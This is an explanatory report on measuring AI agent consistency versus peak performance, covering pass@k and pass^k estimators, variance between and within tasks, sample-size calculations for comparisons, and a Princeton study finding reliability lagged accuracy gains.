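# Consistency versus peak performance in AI models

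## What it means for a model to be consistent

The consistency of an AI model is how similar its results are when it attempts the same task several times under the same conditions. Most published test results give an average score instead, which can hide large differences in consistency. Suppose two agents (AI models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor) each attempt the same ten tasks five times. Agent A solves six of the tasks every time and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each task in three of its five attempts. Both succeed in 30 of 50 attempts, so both score 60%.

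People using Agent A could learn which six tasks it can do and send the other four elsewhere. With Agent B, any task may fail today and succeed tomorrow, so somebody has to check every result. However, Agent B has solved all ten tasks at least once, while Agent A will not get past six however often it tries. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe nearly the same pair and call the agent with the fixed set of successes "far more manageable".

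Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 desktop tasks, and the model's results were very close to Agent A's. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, repeatedly ran GLM-5.1, chosen as a mid-range model inconsistent enough to show variation. Half of the test cases had different outcomes between attempts.

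| Agent | Tasks | All five attempts succeed | Some succeed | None succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (imaginary) | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent B (imaginary) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Aggarwal and colleagues) | 50 | 42 | 2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 (*AgentLens*) | 32 | 15 | 16 | 1 |

### Why every run is a draw

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this a "trial." It also distinguishes the result from what the agent reports. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

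The model runs inside a scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness". This is the program that feeds the model context and carries out its tool calls. A test score measures the model and the scaffold together, so the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent, and may be more or less consistent.

Models produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, about 3.5 English characters on average for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token at random. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before the conversion, so a token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). A lower temperature widens the gaps between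 the scores.

The database company Neo4j gives an example with three candidate words. At temperature 1, "spaceman" has a 66.5% chance of being picked, "toy" 24.5% and "friend" 9.0%. The chance of "spaceman" rises to 86.7% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 50.6% at temperature 2. Changing the temperature never changes which word is most likely, second or third. But even at 0.5, the model picks "toy" or "friend" more than one time in eight.

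A single pick of this kind may be harmless, but each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so an early difference can change everything after it. GPT-6 Astra, at its low effort setting, wrote 1,579 tokens per task on average in the desktop test, so an average run depended on more than a thousand picks, as well as on what the tools returned. For each task, a model has a distribution of possible runs, some good and some bad, rather than a single answer. Each actual run is one draw from that distribution, and the success rate is the share of the distribution that succeeds.

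A single run is weak evidence about the distribution of a model's results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times, an unusually large number of repeats. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Identical runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on this score, while the averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095. Comparing two pairings on three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time. These results come from one task, and small samples would be more reliable on a task where good and bad agents scored further apart.

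Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model choose the top-scoring token every time, reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero. Rabanser and colleagues trace this kind of remaining variation to the way servers carry out the arithmetic. Many users cannot change the setting anyway. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

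### Accuracy, determinism, robustness and calibration

A model can be consistent without being accurate, since accuracy is how often its results are right. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task that several models attempted three times. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three. The Doubao model was more consistent, but that is no reason to prefer it. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always fails in the same way as "perfectly consistent and entirely unreliable".

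Models fail consistently often enough to matter. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 50 bugs from well-known Python projects, with five runs per bug. On 19 of the bugs, the agent submitted a patch in every run and every patch failed the project's tests. The failed patches for the same bug shared much of their code, with an average overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for patches to unrelated bugs. The agent had misread the bug in the same way each time, rather than making a different mistake in each run by chance. A user who reruns an agent and treats agreement as a sign of correctness will be misled on these tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found the same pattern on hard questions, where automatic scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent cases as incorrect.

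Determinism is a stricter property than consistency. A deterministic program returns identical output for identical input, while a consistent one only has to produce equally good results. In one desktop task from the study by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had to clean up a column of movie titles in a spreadsheet. It got full marks in all five runs but needed 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run it entered formulas row by row, and in the shortest it filled the whole column with a single formula, which cut the time from 97 seconds to 40.

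Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcome, path and cost separately because different users need different kinds. An auditor may need the steps to come in the same order, while a finance department may need the bill to stay the same. A model can also be consistent in one way but not another. In Mehta's tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet varied least in its number of steps and fixed the most bugs, but its patches for any one bug differed from each other more than those of the other three models did. Here, "consistency" without a qualifier means consistency of outcome.

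Robustness is getting the same result when the wording or the surroundings change. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an AI travel agent that books the right flight when the user asks for "Friday morning" and the wrong one when the user's colleague writes "Friday AM". If it does so every time, it is perfectly consistent on each wording but not robust. Testing robustness therefore requires changing the conditions that a consistency test holds fixed.

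A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In another imaginary case from the same paper, a code reviewer issues warnings with 90% confidence, but only 55% of them are right. A team that lets the reviewer block any change it flags with more than 85% confidence ends up with dozens of sound changes stuck in the queue. A model can be calibrated without being consistent, and the reverse is also possible. Agent B would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 60% confidence before every task, but its users still wouldn't know which run would fail. If Agent A reported 100% confidence before every task, it would remain fully consistent while being badly overconfident on four tasks out of ten.

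Reliability is broader than consistency. It also covers robustness and predictable failure, and Rabanser and colleagues add limits on the harm a failure can do. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. That definition is hard to apply to agents because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which conditions an agent will meet.

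### Variation between tasks and within a task

Fifty results from ten tasks can differ because some tasks are harder than others (variation between tasks) or because the same task can come out differently from run to run (variation within a task). If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, Agents A and B both average 0.6, and the variance of each agent's results is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. All of Agent A's variance is between tasks, because each task gives the same result on every run, while all of Agent B's is within tasks, because every task has the same success rate.

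Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting this split beside the average. They measure it with the intraclass correlation, which is the between-task variance divided by the sum of the between-task and within-task variance. It equals 1 for Agent A and 0 for Agent B. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with a correlation of 0.304, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs of the same question. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.629.

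As they acknowledge, the measure also drops when the tasks are all about equally hard. An agent that solved each task in 95 of 100 runs would score 0, the same as Agent B. The variance within tasks, used by itself, distinguishes the two agents (0.0475 against 0.24).

The share of variance that falls within tasks depends heavily on the tasks and on how the share is calculated. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, repeated trials of one scenario contributed more variance than the differences between scenarios on all nine measures. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which covers reasoning problems, attributes around 1% of the variance to repetition, but that figure only captures whether one whole repeat of a benchmark goes better than another. If one question flips from right to wrong while another flips from wrong to right, the overall score stays the same, and both flips count towards the unexplained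 remainder, which is about a quarter of the total. The total also includes differences between benchmarks and between systems, which makes every other share smaller.

From here on, this report is mainly about variation within a task. Difficulty still matters, because an agent's results don't vary on a task it always solves or never solves.

### The claim that steadiness can be worth more than peaks

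A steady model can be worth more than one whose best runs are brilliant but rare, though not always. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) sets agents to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Success there depends on whether the best run brings a new insight, and failed runs use up only some computing time. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every day would be consistent but useless. Consistency also has very little value when the score is low, such as 0.10.

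In other settings the claim is close to obvious. A customer who asks an airline's agent for a refund gets one run. If the agent approves the request in three runs out of five, as in another example from Rabanser and colleagues, two customers with identical cases may get opposite answers, and the agent's ability to get it right doesn't help the one who was refused. Anthropic similarly distinguishes tools for which one success in several attempts is enough from agents whose users expect every attempt to work. Agent B would be the better choice for the first kind of use, provided someone can pick out the successful attempt, but there seems to be little reason to choose it for the second.

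The claim raises three questions. The first is how to measure consistency, since an average alone cannot show it. The second is when the claim holds, and how much average or peak performance is worth giving up for a steadier model. The third is what happens once a run starts to go wrong. An agent changes files, records and bookings as it works, and its later steps build on earlier ones, so a small mistake may stay small or may spoil everything that follows. A model that detects its mistakes and recovers can make more of them without failing than a model that carries on.

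## How average, best and worst results are measured

Pass@1 is the chance that a single run of a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. Most published scores are of this kind. Two other measures, also averaged over tasks, use several runs of each task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read as "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. With k = 1, all three measures are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level. The gap between them shows how much the results vary from run to run.

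Suppose each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p. For that task, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Agent A, from the first section, has p = 1 on six tasks and p = 0 on four. Its result on each task is the same in every run, so it scores 60% on both pass@5 and pass^5. If Agent B has p = 0.6 on every task, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%, and its pass^5 is 0.6^5, or 7.8%.

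Pass@k comes from code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on 164 small Python problems. Each problem came with unit tests, short programs that check whether the code works. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which attempt succeeded. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts. When the researchers chose one of the 100 answers without running the tests, by taking the one with the highest average probability per token, the model solved 44.5%. A single attempt solved 37.7%, so most of the gain from repetition depended on the tests. A large k also lets very rare successes raise the score substantially. Codex solved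 one of the problems in about 0.5% of attempts, which is enough for a pass@100 of 39% on that problem.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where nobody picks the best of several runs. Agents handled requests such as returns and exchanges from a customer played by a second model. A run succeeded if the shop's database ended in the one correct state and the customer had received the necessary information. GPT-4o, the best model tested, averaged 61.2% on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer's wording changed from run to run. This pass^8 therefore measures some robustness to changes in wording as well as consistency.

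### Estimating from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p for a real task, so testers estimate pass@k and pass^k from n recorded runs, of which c succeeded. One could do exactly k runs and note whether any or all of them worked, but that wastes information and gives very noisy results. Chen and colleagues did 200 runs per problem and considered every possible group of k runs among them. The number of such groups is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things from n. C(n − c, k) of the groups contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes, so the estimates for one task are:

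- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks. With 30 successes in 50 runs of a task, the estimates are 99.3% for pass@5 and 6.7% for pass^5, close to Agent B's true values. With 3 successes in 5 runs, the estimates are 100% and 0%, because there is only one group of five runs and it contains both successes and failures.

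Two formulas are used for pass^k, and their results can differ widely when k is close to n, the number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task. Ten runs contain 45 groups of eight, and only one group leaves out both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 16.8% instead. Yao and colleagues count groups, while Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, an explainer for developers, defines the measure as (c/n)^k, where c is the number of successful runs.

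Both numbers estimate the same unknown quantity, p^8. The power formula would be exactly right if the true success rate were 80%, but an agent with a different rate can also succeed in 8 of 10 runs. One way to compare the formulas is to apply each to many sets of ten runs by an agent whose true rate is 80%, and whose true pass^8 is therefore 16.8%.

| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Estimate from counting groups | Estimate from (c/n)^8 |
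|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all sets | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

Counting groups gives the right answer on average, while the power formula gives one that is much too high. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) attribute this to the curve p^k getting steeper as p rises, so a lucky set of runs raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. By the same reasoning, putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average.

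The group count is right on average but very erratic for a single task. In the example, it has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points around a true value of 16.8%. Over a benchmark with many tasks, the errors largely cancel. More runs also help. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the group count gives 15.6%, close to the power formula's result.

It is therefore a mistake to read the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row succeed. That chance would require a success rate of about 62%, but the agent succeeded in 80% of its runs. Ten runs are too few to determine the real chance. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for 8 successes in 10 runs is 49% to 94%, so the chance of eight successes in a row could be anything from 0.3% to more than 60%.

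Eight users differ from eight runs of one task because users may ask for different things, and they behave differently even when they make the same request. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers different personalities in *AgentWorld* and saw pass rates of 50% and 100% on the same task, depending on the personality. That experiment included only 19 simulations.

### Why the average cannot be raised to a power

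If each of k users brings a task drawn at random, the chance that all of them succeed is pass@1 to the power k. Schmid uses this formula to calculate that an agent with a 70% success rate has a 34.3% chance of handling three rebooking requests in a row. Agents A and B are equally good by this standard. Each has a 7.8% chance of satisfying five random users, since Agent A succeeds only if all five bring one of its six good tasks. The agents differ when the same task is repeated, which is the situation pass^k describes.

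Raising a benchmark's average success rate to the power k underestimates pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on all k attempts at a task, whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a success rate of 90% on one task and 30% on another. The average is 60%, and 0.6^5 is 7.8%. However, pass^5 is 59% for the easy task and 0.2% for the hard one, so the true average is almost 30%.

For real agents, raising the average success rate to the power k greatly underestimates pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k runs. GPT-4o's average of 61.2% in the retail test would imply a pass^8 of 2%, about a twelfth of the measured value. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of runs, which would imply a pass^3 of 19%, but the measured value was 45.4%.

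Calculating pass@k from the average success rate, as if every task were equally hard, also makes it too high. Over ten runs per task, GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time. An agent with a 57.6% chance on every task would have scored 99.98% and 0.4%. The measured results are more informative than the average or this calculation because they show that GPT-5 solved about 36% of the tasks every time, 42% sometimes and 22% never.

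### Other measures of steadiness

An agent's pass^k score rises with both its ability and its consistency. Other measures are meant to isolate consistency, or to handle work that is graded rather than marked pass or fail. The table shows the true values of these measures for Agents A and B and for an agent that fails every run. In the percentile rows, a success counts as 100 points.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent that always fails |
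|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% | 0% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 90th percentile, averaged over tasks | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Gap between 90th and 10th percentiles | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Share of variance between tasks | 1 | 0 | undefined |

Rabanser and colleagues used a measure called **outcome consistency** when they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. For a task with success rate p, it equals (2p − 1)². This formula comes from dividing the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1. An agent scores 1 on a task it always solves or never solves, and 0 on a task it solves half the time.

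By design, the measure does not show whether an agent usually succeeds or fails. A task solved 80% of the time and one solved 20% of the time both score 0.36, so the score means little without the success rate. With few runs, the measure also makes agents look steadier than they are, because all the runs can succeed or fail by luck. On average, this raises the score by 4p(1 − p) divided by the number of runs, where p is the probability of success on each run. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will average 0.20 instead of 0, and Agent B will average 0.23 instead of 0.04. Two agents' scores are comparable only if both had the same number of runs, and even then the less steady agent's score is inflated more.

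**Percentile measures** suit work scored on a scale. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* to study models that receive a task piece by piece. They ran each instruction ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100. A model's "aptitude" on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its scores, which approximates its best work. Its "unreliability" is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They averaged both measures over all instructions.

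Separate measures of aptitude and unreliability show changes that an average can hide. If an average falls from 90 to 60, every run may have scored 30 points lower, or the best runs may have scored as high as before while the worst scored much lower. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found both patterns when it spread questions over several turns of a conversation. Models that answered without looking anything up lost aptitude with no change in unreliability, while models that could retrieve documents kept their aptitude but became much less reliable.

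Like outcome consistency, the gap doesn't show how well a model performs. A model that scores 10 out of 100 every time has a gap of zero. Percentiles also leave out the extremes. A disaster in one run out of fifty doesn't affect the 10th percentile, though it may be what a user most needs to know about. Percentiles also work poorly for pass-or-fail tasks, which made up four of the six kinds of task that Laban and colleagues used. With ten runs, a task solved twice and a task solved eight times both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100.

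**The share of variance between tasks** is the intraclass correlation from the first section. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two agents that are both right 73% of the time, one with a share of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. On the same tasks, the agent with 0.66 is clearly steadier, because equal accuracy gives both agents the same total variance, and a larger share between tasks leaves less variance between repeated attempts at the same task.

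The share of variance that lies between tasks can mislead when models differ in accuracy. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's share was about twice GPT-4o's, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent. But their figures imply a variance within tasks of about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.043 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5's results varied more from run to run. GPT-4o's varied less because it was nearly always wrong. GPT-5 had the higher share because it solved some questions reliably and others hardly ever, which added even more variance between tasks. Outcome consistency would rank GPT-4o higher, at roughly 0.83 against 0.62 for GPT-5. Neither ranking shows which model is more useful, but the variance within tasks indicates how much a rerun is likely to change the result.

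### How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

One agent may beat another because it is better, because the test happened to include tasks that suit it, or because its runs came out well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true average for the pool, is then the square root of

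(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n

for n tasks with K runs each. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the variance within tasks is 1/6. A test of 100 tasks with one run each has a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. Five runs per task reduce it to 3.4 points, and no number of further runs can bring it below 2.9. Spending the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks gives 2.2 points.

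For measuring the average, adding tasks is therefore more useful than adding runs. Measuring consistency, however, requires more than one run per task. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their variance shares settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier GAIA questions and about 32 on the hardest. With only two runs, GPT-4o's share on the hardest questions was 0.428 instead of 0.304. Most benchmarks also have a fixed list of tasks, so once a tester has used them all, only more runs can improve precision.

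Testers often mistakenly treat each run as a new task. In November 2026, Milletarì and Kundu, of Microsoft, set out a hierarchical method that avoids this error. The tester computes each task's success rate from its runs, then averages those rates across tasks. The error estimate for that average accounts for variance both between runs of the same task and between tasks. If the tasks belong to larger groups, such as banking and retail, the tester applies the same method again at the group level.

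In one worked example, 20 simulated tasks with 20 runs each average 48%. Pooling all 400 results as if they were independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval from 43% to 53%. The hierarchical method gives a standard error of 7.3 points and an interval from 34% to 63%. More runs per task would keep shrinking the pooled standard error, but the uncertainty from sampling only 20 tasks would remain. Mustahsan and colleagues make this pooling mistake in the first confidence interval they recommend, although a later formula in their paper separates the variance between tasks from the variance between runs of the same task.

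The wide interval applies to the pool of possible tasks. For the agent's performance on these 20 tasks alone, the variance between tasks is excluded and the standard error is 2.0 points. A company that has listed every kind of request its agent will face could reasonably use this smaller figure, but anyone claiming that one model is better at customer service in general needs to use the larger one.

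Comparisons between two agents have an advantage if both attempt the same tasks. Tasks that are hard for one agent are usually hard for the other, so the difference in score on each task varies less than the scores themselves. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a true difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ²

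Here δ is the difference to be detected, σ²_A and σ²_B are the two agents' within-task variances, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between their true success rates. The next table applies the formula with Miller's example values of 1/6 for each σ² and 1/9 for ω².

| Runs per task, for each agent | Tasks needed to detect 3 points | Tasks needed to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
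| 1 | 3,876 | 349 |
| 5 | 1,551 | 140 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 114 |
| Unlimited | 969 | 88 |

(Miller derives the 1/9 from evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of one half between the agents. Those assumptions actually give 1/12, which would lower the bottom row by a quarter.)

Few agent benchmarks are large enough for the middle column. The retail half of τ-bench, with 115 tasks, could only just detect a 10-point difference with ten runs per task. Milletarì and Kundu cite a study of coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues in which small reported improvements were about as large as the noise. Related tasks make differences even harder to detect, because ten questions about one document provide less information than ten questions about ten documents. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled once the calculation accounted for this.

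Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a more precise score. In one example, a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The score from one run is therefore no more precise than before, and extra runs no longer help. The test also no longer measures the model as people use it.

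The choice of measure affects what a comparison can detect. To measure dependable success, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count the tasks solved in every run under one setting but not the other, then use McNemar's test to check whether the gains outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain. That count misses an improvement from one success in three runs to two, so they also compare the number of successes on each task. When they made the instructions clearer for the model Kimi 2.5, the net gain of nine dependably solved tasks was too small to rule out chance, but the average rise of 0.14 successes per task, out of a possible three, was large enough to do so.

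Using several measures together can show what kind of improvement an agent has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in all five business areas. Its pass^k scores also rose, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training had mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and had enabled it to solve few new ones. The averages also hid losses on some tasks. In banking support, where the average gain was largest, the success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28.

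## Whether consistency is separate from ability

Further training made the Qwen model in the last example both more able and more consistent. Developers need to measure and build consistency separately only if it doesn't always rise with ability. For example, two equally able models might differ widely in consistency, or a new model might beat its predecessor on average without being more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most detailed case for treating ability and reliability as separate.

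### The Princeton study

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 GAIA questions, which call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. An earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero if the model supported it.

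Further runs tested robustness. Some used five paraphrases of each instruction, written by GPT-4o. In others, tools had a 20% chance of failing, or returned their data under different names and in different formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts: consistency (of outcome, path and cost), robustness, and how closely the agent's stated confidence matched the actual result. The group reports harmful errors separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

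Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Tool failures and format changes had little effect on most models, but many did worse when only the wording of the instruction changed. On average, the confidence of newer models matched their accuracy more closely than that of older models, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

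Outcome consistency was low for every model, ranging from 0.31 to 0.77 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's online dashboard page *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and from 0.52 to 0.72 on its page *Consistency on GAIA*. (An early preprint of the study miscalculated this measure, and the version published at the 2026 ICML conference corrects it.) Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* conclude that scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem.

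The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action in every run but in a different order. The group compared runs by their mix of actions and by the number of edits needed to turn one run's action sequence into another's. On τ-bench, similarity was 0.82 to 0.89 for the mix and 0.70 to 0.79 for the sequence. But only the size of this gap is a finding, because any difference in the mix also requires edits to the sequence, so the sequence score can never exceed the mix score.

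### The objection that ability makes reliability redundant

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can be certain of every answer without being overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would therefore need no separate attention if models were perfectly accurate, but they call this argument "practically vacuous" today because frontier models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

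A model's average success rate sets upper and lower limits on its consistency. For a given average, no agent can be more consistent than one like Agent A or less consistent than one like Agent B.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Possible range of pass^5 | Possible range of pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 8% to 60% | 0.004% to 60% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% to 90% | 12% to 90% |
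| 99% | 0.96 | 95% to 99% | 82% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 99.5% to 99.9% | 98% to 99.9% |

An average success rate of 60% reveals almost nothing about consistency. At 99%, consistency hardly matters to someone who needs five successes in a row, but it still matters to someone who needs twenty. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

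Their point about harder benchmarks is weaker. Researchers replace a benchmark once models do well on it, but an airline's refund requests don't get harder every year. If a job stays equally hard, a model that keeps improving will eventually reach the lower rows of the table, and the objection will then be right for that job.

Some evidence suggests that consistency depends partly on ability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) ran 13 models four times per task. In the first setting, the eight weaker models had wide gaps between their best and worst results. In the second, where every model's best results were lower, the five stronger models also became less reliable, because their steadiness had depended partly on the tasks being easy for them. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that larger open models made fewer errors per step, but the correlation with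 the logarithm of model size was only 0.36.

For present-day agents, the group's reply holds up. The table below shows seven of the 13 agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for τ-bench. The last column gives the score that an equally accurate agent would average over five runs if all tasks were equally hard for it, as they are for Agent B.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
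|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 80.8% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 78.5% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 65.4% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 59.2% | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 56.2% | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 32.1% | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The agents with 59.2% and 56.2% accuracy are about equally able, but one is far more consistent. The agent with 78.5% accuracy is one of the best on the list, yet its successes are spread over the tasks almost as evenly as Agent B's. With only 26 tasks, each consistency score has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.35 is probably real, but the difference between 0.65 and 0.50 could easily be due to chance.

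### How much depends on the index and the benchmarks

The finding that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy depends heavily on how the group built its index. Overall reliability and accuracy have a correlation of 0.92 among the τ-bench agents on the dashboard and 0.80 among the 12 agents listed for GAIA, so more accurate agents were nearly always more reliable by this index. But from the least to the most accurate τ-bench agent, reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.88, while accuracy rises from 32% to 83%. Since the two scales measure different things, it isn't clear how far reliability should have risen to keep up with accuracy.

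Two features of the index help explain this. The confidence part depends on accuracy, because an agent that claims 100% confidence on every task gets a score equal to its accuracy. Most models were also already close to the maximum on tool failures and changed formats, so their scores on those parts had little room to rise.

Outcome consistency alone is better evidence for a separate property, since its correlation with accuracy is only 0.25 on τ-bench and 0.08 on GAIA. Some caution is still needed because the measure counts steady failure as consistency. On GAIA, an agent with 20.0% accuracy scores 0.72 and one with 71.5% scores 0.70. If each agent found all questions equally hard, the weaker one would still score 0.49 and the stronger one 0.35. The weaker agent gets more of its score from failing most of the time, which probably explains part of the finding that smaller models are as consistent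 as larger ones.

The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results. There is some evidence that consistency depends on the model and not only on the test. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ranking four models by how much their number of steps varied gave the same order on a question-answering test and on bug fixing. But four models is a small sample, and a model can take a steady number of steps without getting steady outcomes.

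### Failing the same way every time

An agent can be consistently wrong, which suggests that consistency is not only a by-product of ability. *Consistency Amplifies* (Mehta, 2026), a first version of the bug-fixing study described earlier, reports on three models that attempted ten bugs five times each. The more consistent models succeeded more often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet varied least in its number of steps and fixed the bug in 58% of runs, GPT-5 came second on both measures with 32%, and a Llama model varied most and succeeded in 4%. But 71% of Claude's failures came from making the same wrong assumption about a bug in every run.

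The link between consistency and ability across models also weakened when Mehta extended the study to 50 bugs and four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro varied more than GPT-5 in its number of steps, though the difference was not statistically significant. It still fixed the bug in 50% of runs, compared with 44% for GPT-5.

Some consistent failures come from the task and others from the model. All four models failed on eight of the 50 bugs in every run, which suggests that the obvious reading of the bug report was misleading. On another 16 bugs, only one of the models repeatedly produced wrong patches. Mehta asked the agents to explain their understanding of the bug before editing anything, but an agent that has misread a report can still explain its misreading. The request made practically no difference, with Claude's success rate going from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.

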